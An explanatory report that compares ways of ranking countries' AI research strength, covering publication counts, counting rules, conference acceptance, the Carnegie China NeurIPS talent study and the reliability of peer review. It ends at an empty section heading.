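# Do startup valuations and university output show how strong a country's AI research is?

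## What is being compared when countries are ranked in AI research?

Several organisations rank countries by their strength in artificial intelligence (AI). Governments quote the rankings when they plan research spending, and newspapers report them as a race, usually between the United States and China. The organisations cannot measure strength directly, so they count the money invested in startups, the papers researchers publish, the citations those papers receive and the AI systems companies release.

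These counts often rank countries differently. The best-known yearly collection of them, the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has figures in the same chapter that put China first and others that put the United States first. It reports that China accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, against 7.3% for the United States, and for 20.6% of citations, against 12.6%. But it also reports that American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025, while Chinese organisations released 30. A model is a trained AI system, and a notable one is a model that the research group Epoch AI lists as significant, for example because it beat earlier results or drew many citations.

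Research capability is a country's ability to produce new and important AI results. Nobody can observe it directly, so people have to infer it from what goes into research and what comes out of it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Inputs are the money, people and computing power that a country has available for research. At best they show what a country could attempt. Low inputs are fairly strong evidence of a limit, since a country with few AI researchers and no large computers is unlikely to train a leading model. High inputs are much weaker evidence of results, because investors pay for expected profit, and a startup can profit by applying somebody else's research. Counts of people can also be incomplete. Stanford HAI puts the United States first for the number of resident AI authors and inventors, but Zeki, the data company behind that count, identifies talent only outside China, so the ranking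 omits the country that publishes the most papers.

Published output is the number of papers, which at best shows how much research people in a country finish and make public. Stanford HAI, which compiles such counts, writes that "publication volume is not a measure of research quality", because a paper that applies a known method to a new dataset counts as much as the paper that introduced the method. Counting only papers at selective conferences raises the minimum quality, since reviewers there reject most submissions, but it still leaves out work that companies keep private.

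Influence usually means citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. At best, citations show that other researchers noticed a result and had a use for it. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, treats them as a proxy for influence but not for quality, since they also depend on a field's size, its citation habits and the visibility of its researchers. Citations also take time to accumulate, so a paper from last month has almost none, however good it is.

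Working systems come closest to showing capability directly. If a model does something no earlier model could, its makers evidently knew how to build it, even if they published nothing. But a model also depends on computing power, data and a great deal of engineering, and many of the ideas behind it may come from papers written in other countries. The list of notable models also depends on judgement, because Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census.

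Some rankings put China first and others put the United States first, partly because universities publish most AI papers while companies build most notable models. In Stanford HAI's figures, companies made about 92% of the notable models of 2025, and universities working alone made one. Universities produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications with a known institution, and companies about 11%. Counts of papers and models therefore measure the work of largely different institutions, and they can rank different countries first without either being wrong.

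### From preprint to conference

Many AI papers first appear as preprints, manuscripts that authors post on a public server such as arXiv before peer review. Posting a preprint records the date of the result and lets other researchers use it immediately.

Researchers then usually submit the paper to a conference. The leading ones are mainly NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), each held once a year. For the December 2026 NeurIPS meeting, *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, about twenty weeks later.

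The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the steps in between. All authors must enter their names in the submission system by an early deadline, after which nobody can join or leave the list. The paper has at most nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices, and does not name its authors. Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not learn each other's identities. In practice, reviewers may still find out who wrote a paper, because the organisers allow signed preprints and only tell reviewers not to look for them.

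Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence. The authors read the reviews and reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves. Then an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends accepting or rejecting it, and more senior chairs compare the recommendations to keep standards consistent across batches.

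NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 26.6%. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, with an author standing beside a large printed summary to answer visitors' questions. The organisers select some posters as "spotlights" and choose a very few papers for talks, called orals. NeurIPS (2025) listed 87 orals in its fact sheet, about one for every sixty accepted papers.

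Posters and oral presentations in a conference's main track pass the same review, but workshop papers do not go through it, even though workshops take place at the same event and CVs often list their papers with the conference's name. When Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) collected Hungary's papers at top computer science conferences for *Beyond Journals*, they had to separate workshop and demonstration papers from main conference papers by hand, because many authors had listed them all as main conference papers. Anyone who counts conference papers by country has to do the same sorting.

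The conferences also differ in whether authors must attend. NeurIPS requires an author to register for every accepted paper and may revoke acceptance if nobody presents it in person. ICML made attendance optional for 2026 and treats absent authors equally in the proceedings. ICML's policy should help researchers who cannot get a visa or pay for the trip, although NeurIPS lets someone else present when the authors have a serious reason not to attend.

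### Why conferences count for more than journals

A German Research Foundation report cited by Tapolcai and colleagues found that computer science is the only field where conference papers play the central part. In most sciences, a result becomes official when a journal publishes it.

Speed is a large part of why conferences dominate computer science publishing. Pham, Klamma and Jarke (2011), in *Development of Computer Science Disciplines*, say that journals take a year or more to decide on a paper and conferences about six months, and they date the dominance of conferences to the early 1980s. Conference deadlines are also fixed in advance, unlike journal reviewing times. Tapolcai and colleagues add that people meet at conferences and start working together, and that companies can survey a year's best results there in a few days, which is why large firms fund the events.

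*Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (Halpern and Parkes, 2011) proposed that journals certify research and conferences spread it quickly. In AI, preprints now spread results faster than any conference could, and acceptance at a leading conference serves as certification. Journals keep some advantages, chiefly room for full proofs and extra experiments and a slower, more detailed review. Some journal papers are also presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) invited presentations of 88 papers from three journals at its December meeting, a small addition to several thousand conference papers.

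Journals publish more AI papers than conferences do. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, including about 124,000 in journals and 62,000 at conferences of every standard. NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026 together accepted fewer than 12,000 papers, equal to under 5% of that total. A country's overall paper count therefore consists almost entirely of work published elsewhere.

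Counting only journal papers has the opposite problem, because it leaves out influential conference papers. Hungary's universities have long judged computer scientists mainly by journals. Tapolcai and colleagues note that the fourth author of one of this century's most influential papers would barely meet Hungary's minimum requirements for a PhD, because most of that person's publications are conference papers. They estimate that the top class of conferences, which includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, is more selective than the top tenth of journals. They give acceptance rates of 10% to 20% for that class, a little lower than the roughly 25% that NeurIPS and ICML now accept.

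### The databases behind the counts

Most national paper counts come from bibliographic databases, which are catalogues with one record for each scholarly work. A record normally lists the title, authors, their institutions, the journal or conference, the date and the works cited. OpenAlex is free and open, and Hung reports that it covers over 245 million works. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the data company Clarivate, require subscriptions and choose journals and conference series through editorial review. Dimensions, from the company Digital Science, links papers to research grants and patents.

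To rank countries from these records, an analyst must first decide which papers are about AI. Stanford HAI uses a program to classify English-language papers in OpenAlex by their titles and abstracts, so it does not count work in Chinese-language journals. Hung's figures come from the OECD's AI observatory, which also draws on OpenAlex but keeps only papers filed under AI or machine learning. It therefore leaves out computer vision papers with neither label.

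The analyst must then assign each paper to a country, usually by the author's affiliation, which is the institution named on the paper. Hung reports that OpenAlex has this information for only about 51% of AI publications. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, 39% of publications have no known country. These gaps would distort a ranking little if they were spread evenly across the world, but nobody has shown that they are.

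Crunchbase, PitchBook and Tracxn keep records of private companies and their funding rounds, in which a company sells shares to investors. A typical entry gives the date, the amount, the investors and sometimes the valuation, which is the price the deal implies for the whole company. Staff compile the entries from announcements, official filings, news reports and voluntary disclosures by companies and investors, so an undisclosed deal may be missing or listed with estimated figures. A laboratory inside a large corporation raises no funding rounds of its own, so Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, could be the strongest research group in a country and add nothing to that country's startup funding.

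### Validity and reliability

Each of these measures can be judged on its validity, meaning whether it tracks research capability, and its reliability, meaning whether repeating the measurement would give the same result.

AI paper counts are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Hung gives mainland China nearly 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025, double the 17.8% that Stanford HAI gives for 2024, though both figures come from OpenAlex. One year of growth cannot explain the gap. Much of it arises because Stanford HAI includes publications of unknown country in its total, while Hung counts only papers with a known affiliation. Excluding the unknowns from Stanford HAI's total raises China's share to about 29%. Different definitions of AI and different ways of dividing credit for joint papers probably explain much of the rest. Hung also warns that figures for a single year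 can change from one download to the next.

Conference counts also differ slightly between sources. *nips statistics*, a page on Paper Copilot, a website that tallies conference results, lists 77 oral presentations at NeurIPS 2025, while the official fact sheet lists 87.

Peer review is also a noisy measurement. NeurIPS's program chairs wrote that growth in submissions, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, had made reviewing noisier, partly because they had to recruit less experienced reviewers. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end arguments with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

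A reliable measure can still be invalid. Two people counting journal papers by Hungary's computer scientists would get nearly the same number, but both would miss much of the best work, which is published in conference proceedings.

The two kinds of failure also behave differently as a country's output grows. Suppose a conference accepted one in four submissions at random. A country with 2,000 submissions would expect 500 acceptances, with a standard deviation of about 19, or 4%. A country with 20 submissions would expect five, with a standard deviation of about two, or nearly 40%. Luck therefore matters little when comparing the United States with China, but a great deal when ranking small countries on a single year's papers. A systematic error does not shrink relative to output in this way. If a database lacks affiliations for half of a country's papers, the missing share is the same whether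 the country publishes a hundred papers or a hundred thousand.

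## How is a conference paper credited to a country?

Most rankings assign papers to countries by author affiliation, so a paper by a Brazilian student at a university in Toronto adds to Canada's total. If all of a paper's authors work in one country, that country gets full credit. If they work in several, the analyst needs a rule for dividing the credit, and the choice of rule can change which country ranks first.

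### Four counting rules

Whole counting gives each country on a paper one full credit, no matter how many of the authors are from that country. Stanford HAI uses this method, as does the *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, an online tool from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's example, a paper by two French authors and one Spanish author counts once for France and once for Spain.

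Fractional counting splits one credit per paper among countries in proportion to the number of authors in each. Hung, who uses this rule, describes a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. The United States receives four sixths of the credit, and China and France receive one sixth each.

First-author counting credits the whole paper to the country of the person listed first, who in AI has usually done most of the work. A head count adds up each country's authors instead of its papers.

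Suppose a conference accepts three papers. Paper A has three authors, the first two in China and the third in the United States. Paper B has two authors, the first in the United States and the second in the United Kingdom. Paper C has one author, in China.

| Rule | China | United States | United Kingdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Fractional counting | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 3 |
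| First author | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Head count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

China and the United States tie under whole counting, but China gets exactly twice as much credit under fractional counting. The United Kingdom gets a fifth of all credits under one rule and none under another.

Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, because each extra country on a paper adds a credit without reducing any other country's. In *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026), 504 papers produced 780 country credits under this rule, about one and a half per paper. First-author counting ignores everyone else on the paper, including a senior researcher who may have had the idea. Fractional counting treats all authors as equal contributors, which they seldom are. A head count gives a paper with twenty authors twenty times the weight of a paper with one, and the analyst must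 also decide how to count people with several papers. If one person wrote paper C and was also the first author of paper A, China has three authorships but only two authors.

A common variation credits institutions and then adds up the credits by country. Suppose every institution gets a full credit and paper A's two Chinese authors work at different universities. China then gets two credits from paper A, for a total of three, while the United States has a total of two. A country whose universities often write papers together gets more credits under this method, even if it produces no more papers.

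Fractional counting is the most defensible of these rules for measuring a country's share of the world's research, because its credits add up to the number of papers. Whole counting instead measures how many papers a country had some part in.

### One set of papers, two leaders

ICLR 2026 shows how much the rule can matter. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, collected the affiliations on more than 5,000 accepted papers and published a chart that spread widely on social media. The chart gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on. The South China Morning Post reported in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions, and the United States for about 32%. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first with 332 papers.

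Lopushanskyy also published other versions of the count. Counting only the first author's institution left Tsinghua in the lead but cut its total to 174. Splitting one credit per paper among the participating institutions gave mainland China 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

The counting rule probably does not explain the whole change from a twelve-point lead to a tie. The 44% is a share of the fifty largest contributors, whereas the 28.1% is a share of the total, which includes hundreds of smaller institutions. Sallan also points out that authors sometimes write only "Department of Computer Science", without a country, and that the dataset files many such entries under "Other". A clean test would apply both counting rules to the same institutions.

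### Hong Kong

The United States leads mainland China by only 0.2 percentage points in the fractional count, so which country is ahead depends on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Hong Kong's institutions had 7.7% on the viral chart, and adding that to the mainland's 44% gives China more than half. Hong Kong's fractional share must be smaller than 7.7%, but 0.3 points would be enough to put China ahead.

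Analysts usually count Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Hung's figures cover only the mainland, because OpenAlex follows an international list that gives Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan separate country codes. Sallan also uses separate codes, and Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately in its count of notable models. Hong Kong is part of China but runs its own universities and research funding, so it makes more sense to leave it out when judging Beijing's research policy and to include it when judging what the Chinese state could draw on.

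Under whole counting, a paper with authors in Shenzhen and Hong Kong earns one credit for mainland China and one for Hong Kong, so adding the two totals counts it twice. Sallan's records contain several such papers. Fractional shares can be added without double counting because each paper's credits sum to one.

### How many papers did NeurIPS accept in 2025?

Before anyone can work out a country's share, they need a total, and for NeurIPS 2025 sources give 5,290, 5,526 and 5,823.

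The 5,290 covers only the main track. The conference's poster sessions also include papers from NeurIPS's two other tracks, one for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and one for position papers, which argue for a point of view.

The Carnegie study described below covers 5,823 papers, apparently because it includes the position track and the datasets and benchmarks track as well as the main track. The position track accepted 40 of 496 submissions, according to NeurIPS (2025). Subtracting those and the main track's papers leaves 493. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives 1,995 submissions for that track but no number of acceptances. If it accepted 493, its rate was 24.7%, very close to its 25.3% in 2024 and to the main track's 24.5%. This is an inference, but so close a match is probably not a coincidence.

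Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* shows that the 5,526 papers include 5,275 accepted papers and 251 rejected ones, a small fraction of the more than 16,000 that the main track rejected. The accepted count is still fifteen short of the official main-track figure, for no stated reason. Dividing a country's papers by 5,526 understates its share by about 5%, and dividing its main-track papers by 5,823 understates it by about 9%.

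### Who led at NeurIPS 2025?

Paper Copilot's overview also counts authors by country. China has 12,046 and the United States 9,058, followed by South Korea with 1,120 and the United Kingdom with 1,044. These figures probably count authorships, so that a person with three papers is counted three times, because the eight largest countries add up to 26,167, more than the 25,677 people the Carnegie study counted across all the accepted papers. The list also seems to include Hong Kong under China. Hong Kong is not in the top eight, although the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 entries, close to the 455 for all of Australia, which is eighth.

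AI World, a European project that maps the AI industry, analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) concluded that China had overtaken every other region as the largest contributor and was growing fastest. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that the method counts each distinct affiliation on a paper once. An author with posts at both a university and a company adds two affiliations, which favours countries where many professors also work for companies.

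These affiliations came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and keep personal profiles. A profile can show a new employer although the author did the work at the old one. For ICLR 2026 the team switched to the affiliations printed on the papers, which it considers more robust. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) gives Chinese institutions about 40% of the affiliations on poster papers at that conference and American ones about 30%. (The proportions reverse for the few papers chosen as orals.)

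The Economist found that 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 51% in 2025 had started out in China, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes the same figures as the share of presenting researchers who began their careers in China. Most authors never present, so the two accounts cannot both be exact. Either way, the 51% measures where people come from, and many of them now work in the United States.

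### The Carnegie China study

The most detailed of these tallies is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, published on 23 September 2026. It continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo ran until closing in 2025. Ma and Yang looked at people instead of papers. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025 from their first degree to their current employer and compared the results with the 2022 edition.

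| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Researchers with a first degree from China who work there | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained researchers in the US for each US-trained one in China | 46 | 30 |

Only 13% of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States. Peking University is now the leading institution, replacing Google, which led in 2022. In Europe, ETH Zurich and Oxford fell out of the top ranking. India's share of the researchers dropped by two percentage points, and no Indian institution was in the top ranking in either year.

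The sample is large but not random. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that it consists of authors with full career histories, which researchers enter themselves on OpenReview. Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. Because the sample has more than 10,000 people, chance could shift the main percentages by only about one point. The larger worry is that the 15,000 authors they left out may differ from those they traced.

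The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts China's 2025 share at 40.6% and the United States' at 34.2%, a gap of 6.4 points. For the United States to lead among all authors, it would need to be more than four points ahead among the authors missing from the study. Nothing suggests that it is, and Paper Copilot's count, which does not depend on career histories, puts China further ahead. The ranking of institutions looks less reliable. Stan describes it as a ranking of workplaces and reports that KAIST, a South Korean university, came third. In Paper Copilot's list, KAIST is not in the top eight, and Tsinghua leads Peking University by 859 to 607. Some of the difference may come from which authors complete their profiles.

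The comparison with 2022 also needs some caution, because the earlier edition used a much smaller random sample. But the gap moved by about 26 points in three years, from a 19-point American lead to a 6-point Chinese one, and the change in sampling is unlikely to explain more than part of that.

### Where people work and where they trained

The study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there. For the United States, 34.2% of the sample minus roughly 13% gives a gain of about 2,150 people. For China, 40.6% minus 57% gives a loss of about 1,700. The net flows therefore appear to include all the moves these people have made since their first degrees, some perhaps twenty years ago, rather than only moves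 in 2025. They also cover only the 40% of authors in the sample.

The same figures show that the two countries staff their research differently. China keeps 69% of the people it trained, and only about 100 of the roughly 4,170 researchers in the sample who work there took their first degree elsewhere. The United States keeps 89% of its own graduates, but about two thirds of the researchers working there have a first degree from another country. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants over the past two years, but on these numbers China's rise has come almost entirely from its own graduates.

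Kaiming He's career, as 凤凰网 describes it, shows how the two measures can give different results for the same person. He studied at Tsinghua and took his doctorate in Hong Kong. He then worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks. By one count, it is the most cited research of this century. By affiliation, the paper counts for China, even though an American company owned the laboratory. He now holds posts at MIT and Google DeepMind, so by affiliation his new papers count for the United States, while Carnegie's measure of training still counts him as Chinese.

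Place of work is the better measure of a country's research capability, because a country can only use the researchers it has. Place of training helps show how that capability may change, because a country that depends on foreign graduates can lose them if it restricts visas or if their home countries offer better jobs. Ma and Yang think both factors are already keeping more Chinese researchers at home. Neither measure records nationality, so a Chinese citizen who earned a first degree in California counts as American in origin.

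The size of China's lead also depends on how broad a group is counted. 凤凰网 cites an estimate from Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. Among NeurIPS authors in the Carnegie sample, the ratio is about 1.2 to one. Both ratios can be correct, because the first covers everyone who works on AI and the second covers only people who publish at a leading conference.

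### Papers with no country

All the conference tallies start from a known list of papers, but counts of the whole AI literature depend on databases. In Stanford HAI's data, 39.3% of the 2024 publications have no known country. Leaving them out raises China's share from 17.8% to about 29%, the American share from 7.3% to 12%, and India's from 7.6% to slightly more than 12%.

Stanford HAI's reasons for missing affiliations include institution names that authors left out or wrote in an unusual form, papers signed by a group, and authors with too few publications for the database to infer where they work. Any of these problems could be more common in some countries than in others, which would make the adjusted shares wrong.

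China would still lead the United States even if quite a lot more of the unknown papers were American than Chinese. To erase that lead, the United States would need a share of the unknown papers 27 percentage points higher than China's, but its share of the known papers is 17 points lower. The order of India and the United States is far less certain, because the United States would move ahead if its share of the unknown papers exceeded India's by just one point.

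Missing data can also create apparent trends. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of publications fell by three percentage points in 2024, the same year that the share with no known country jumped, probably because of changes in the database's coverage. When that unknown share rises, every country's share tends to fall, even if its researchers publish as much as before. The American share of citations hardly moved that year, from 13.0% to 12.6%, which is a reason to doubt that the fall in publications was entirely real.

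Sometimes the database used to count papers is missing many of them. Sallan chose Scopus because it records affiliations more consistently than OpenReview, and found 504 papers from ICLR 2025. The conference had accepted 3,703, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, so Scopus held about one in seven. Sallan's ranking put the United States first and China second. This is weak evidence about ICLR 2025 as a whole, because there is no reason to think the papers in Scopus were a random sample. A random sample of that size would be enough to compare two large countries.

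### What counts as an AI paper

Even with the unknown papers left out, Stanford HAI's figure for China is 29%, well below Hung's figure of nearly 36%. One likely reason is that they define an AI paper differently. Stanford HAI uses a program that compares papers with a catalogue of 15,000 topics, and it counts about 41% of all computer science publications as AI. Hung keeps only papers that OpenAlex labels "AI" or "machine learning" and calls the resulting set conservative.

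CSET defines the field with a model trained on the categories that authors and editors assign to preprints. The model finds English-language papers that would probably get an AI category if posted as preprints. For Chinese-language papers, CSET searches for key phrases, and its sources include the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database. CSET can therefore find papers in Chinese that Stanford HAI's method excludes, which should raise China's share. Its staff acknowledge that CSET's method includes some papers that are not about AI and misses some that are.

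None of these definitions is the correct one. Hung cites Liu and colleagues (2021), who compared several ways of searching for AI papers and found that the resulting collections differed greatly in size and content. They concluded that no agreed definition exists.

Counting rules probably widen the gap between 29% and 36% too. Hung splits the credit for a paper between countries, while Stanford HAI gives each country full credit. In the three-paper example, China's share of all credits is 40% under whole counting and 56% under fractional counting, because its authors wrote one paper alone and were the majority on another. If Chinese researchers write a larger proportion of their papers without foreign partners than other countries' researchers do, fractional counting will raise China's share in the real data too. Hung's figure is also for a later year, and is provisional because OpenAlex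 had not yet indexed all the papers of 2025 when Hung downloaded the data. The available figures do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

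## What does acceptance at a leading conference show?

Counts of conference papers are better evidence of quality than counts of all AI papers only if reviewers choose well. Even then, a country can raise its count by submitting more papers, and most conferences do not publish how many papers each country submits.

### Acceptance rates

An acceptance rate, such as the 24.5% for the NeurIPS 2025 main track, is the number of accepted papers divided by the number of submissions, so it depends on which submissions the analyst counts. In 2026, ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, or 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 of these, and the organisers rejected several hundred for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 that received a decision.

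If two countries each have 500 accepted papers, one from 1,500 submissions and the other from 3,000, they would tie in a ranking by accepted papers, even though their acceptance rates are 33% and 17%. The rate can mislead too. The second country might have submitted 1,500 papers as good as the first country's, plus 1,500 weak ones that reviewers rejected. It would then have just as much strong research, and its rate would be lower only because its weaker groups also submitted papers.

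A steady acceptance rate does not prove steady quality either, because it only fixes the share of submissions that get in. If the number of weak submissions doubled and the number of strong ones stayed the same, a constant rate would let in weaker papers. However, *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), a study of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, treats the conference's fairly stable rate of 30% to 40% as a guarantee that acceptance "remains a strong quality signal".

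### Acceptance rates by country

An analyst needs the affiliations on rejected papers to calculate a country's acceptance rate, but most conferences keep those papers private. NeurIPS releases them only if the authors agree, so Paper Copilot has only a small fraction of the papers rejected in 2025. Authors who agree to publish a rejected paper are unlikely to be typical.

A few conferences have published their own national figures. The *General Conference Statistics* for ACL 2020, the main conference on language processing, assign each paper to the country of its contact author. China had the most submissions, 1,084, and 185 acceptances, a rate of 17%. The United States had slightly fewer submissions but 305 acceptances, so its rate must have been above 28%. The organisers warned that submissions were too unevenly distributed for a fair comparison of countries. That matters most for the many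 countries with a handful of papers, and less for comparing two countries with about a thousand submissions each.

Analysts can learn more from ICLR because its reviews and decisions are public on OpenReview, including those for rejected papers. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) describes a dataset of all 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, with author lists, scores and decisions. Analysts still have to infer authors' countries from their profiles or email addresses.

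Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Fairness Disparities in Peer Review*, used email domains to identify where authors were based for 10,289 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022. They compared papers whose authors were mostly in North America with the rest. The acceptance rates predicted by their statistical model differed by about five percentage points between the groups. At the same average review score, the two groups did about equally well, except at a few borderline scores. They found no compelling evidence that the differences were significant. The comparison mainly tests whether the conference treats equally rated papers equally. It is weak evidence of whose papers are better, because it leaves out withdrawn papers, and authors mostly withdraw after poor reviews.

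Rough figures for ICLR 2026 suggest that American papers were accepted at a higher rate than Chinese papers, as at ACL 2020. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which covers accepted and rejected papers together, has 11,395 entries for China, apparently including Hong Kong, and 5,251 for the United States, a ratio of 2.2 to one. China's lead is smaller among accepted papers. AI World's count gives about 1.3 to one, and the viral chart reported by the South China Morning Post gives 1.6 to one with Hong Kong included. Paper Copilot does not explain what an entry is, so the acceptance rates themselves cannot be calculated.

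Any such gap in acceptance rates could also reflect which research areas countries work in. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) disputes the assumption that reviewers in different areas apply the same standard. A country that specialises in a harshly reviewed area would have a low acceptance rate for that reason alone.

### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers randomly into two committees. The committees reviewed the chosen papers independently, and authors replied to each committee separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

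Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment from 2021, when NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions. They copied a random tenth of the papers and gave the copies to different reviewers and area chairs, who did not know about the experiment.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
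| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if both committees had chosen at random | about 75% | 77% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. Many of the disagreements were over papers that the area chairs had marked as borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those cases as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

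Reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. In 2021, one committee accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected. Cortes and Lawrence checked citations seven years after the 2014 conference and found no significant correlation between accepted papers' review scores and their citations. Among rejected papers, most of which later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Acceptance therefore probably shows that a paper met a minimum standard, which is useful when counting thousands of papers, but it is poor evidence that the paper is better than a particular rejected one.

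### Has reviewing become noisier since 2021?

NeurIPS received more than twice as many submissions in 2025 as in 2021, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that size. Newer estimates come from statistical models of ICLR's public scores, and they seem to disagree.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) models the review scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. It separates the part of the scores that reflects the paper from the part that reflects the particular reviewers, then simulates two committees. They disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, close to the NeurIPS results, with no robust trend over the nine years. The model may slightly understate disagreement, since it gave 21.9% with four reviewers per paper, while the real NeurIPS committees in 2021 disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn.

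Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that ICLR's acceptance decisions became clearly less repeatable from 2023 to 2027. They simulated repeats of the conference using the scores that reviewers gave before reading the authors' replies. A repeat of the 2023 conference would accept 56% of the same papers, and a repeat of the 2027 conference 47%. Choosing papers at random would give 32%. The chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

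The decline up to 2025 happened because clearly high scores became rarer and papers bunched around the acceptance line, where small differences of opinion decide the outcome. Careless reviewing does not explain it, since reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before. The drop in 2027 came mostly from changes to the process, as ICLR replaced its six-level scoring scale with a four-level one and each paper had about three reviews instead of nearly four.

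The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Arbuzov and colleagues, like Huang, found no trend in final scores up to 2025, but the studies differ on how much final scores are worth. Reviewers often raise a low score after discussion, which makes a paper's reviewers look more consistent, but they may only be moving towards each other. The 2021 experiment supports this suspicion, because discussion hardly brought the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees any closer. Their correlation was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. The fall between 2023 and 2025 is therefore probably real but modest. The 2027 figures are less certain, because they come from a model of how papers would fare on first impressions alone.

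### Luck in large and small countries

The 2021 experiment confirms that luck has little effect on large totals. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, a difference of about 5%.

The experiment can also be used to estimate how much luck affects a country's total. If two committees disagree on 23% of *n* papers, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, the number of papers one committee accepts has a standard deviation of about √(0.23*n*/2). A country with 10,000 submissions would expect about 2,270 acceptances, give or take 34, or 1.5%. A country with 150 submissions would expect 34, give or take four, or 12%. Two equally good countries with 150 submissions each would differ by ten or more acceptances roughly one year in ten.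 Combining five years of results would reduce the 12% to about 5%, so rankings of small countries should use several years of papers.

Acceptance rates are just as unstable for countries that submit few papers. *2009Q3 Reports* (Su and Wiebe, 2009) lists submissions and acceptances by country for an earlier language-processing conference. South Korea had 8 of 16 papers accepted and the United States 22 of 82. Canada had 2 of 5, so one more rejection would have halved its rate.

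Noise in reviewing also helps countries that submit more papers, and this effect does not average out. In the simulated ICLR 2027, 22% of accepted papers come from the weaker half of submissions, so about 14% of papers in that half get in. At that rate, a country that submitted 1,000 extra papers of below-average quality would gain about 140 acceptances without doing any more strong research. Large totals are reliable, but part of a large total may reflect how many papers a country submits.

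### Posters and orals at ICLR 2026

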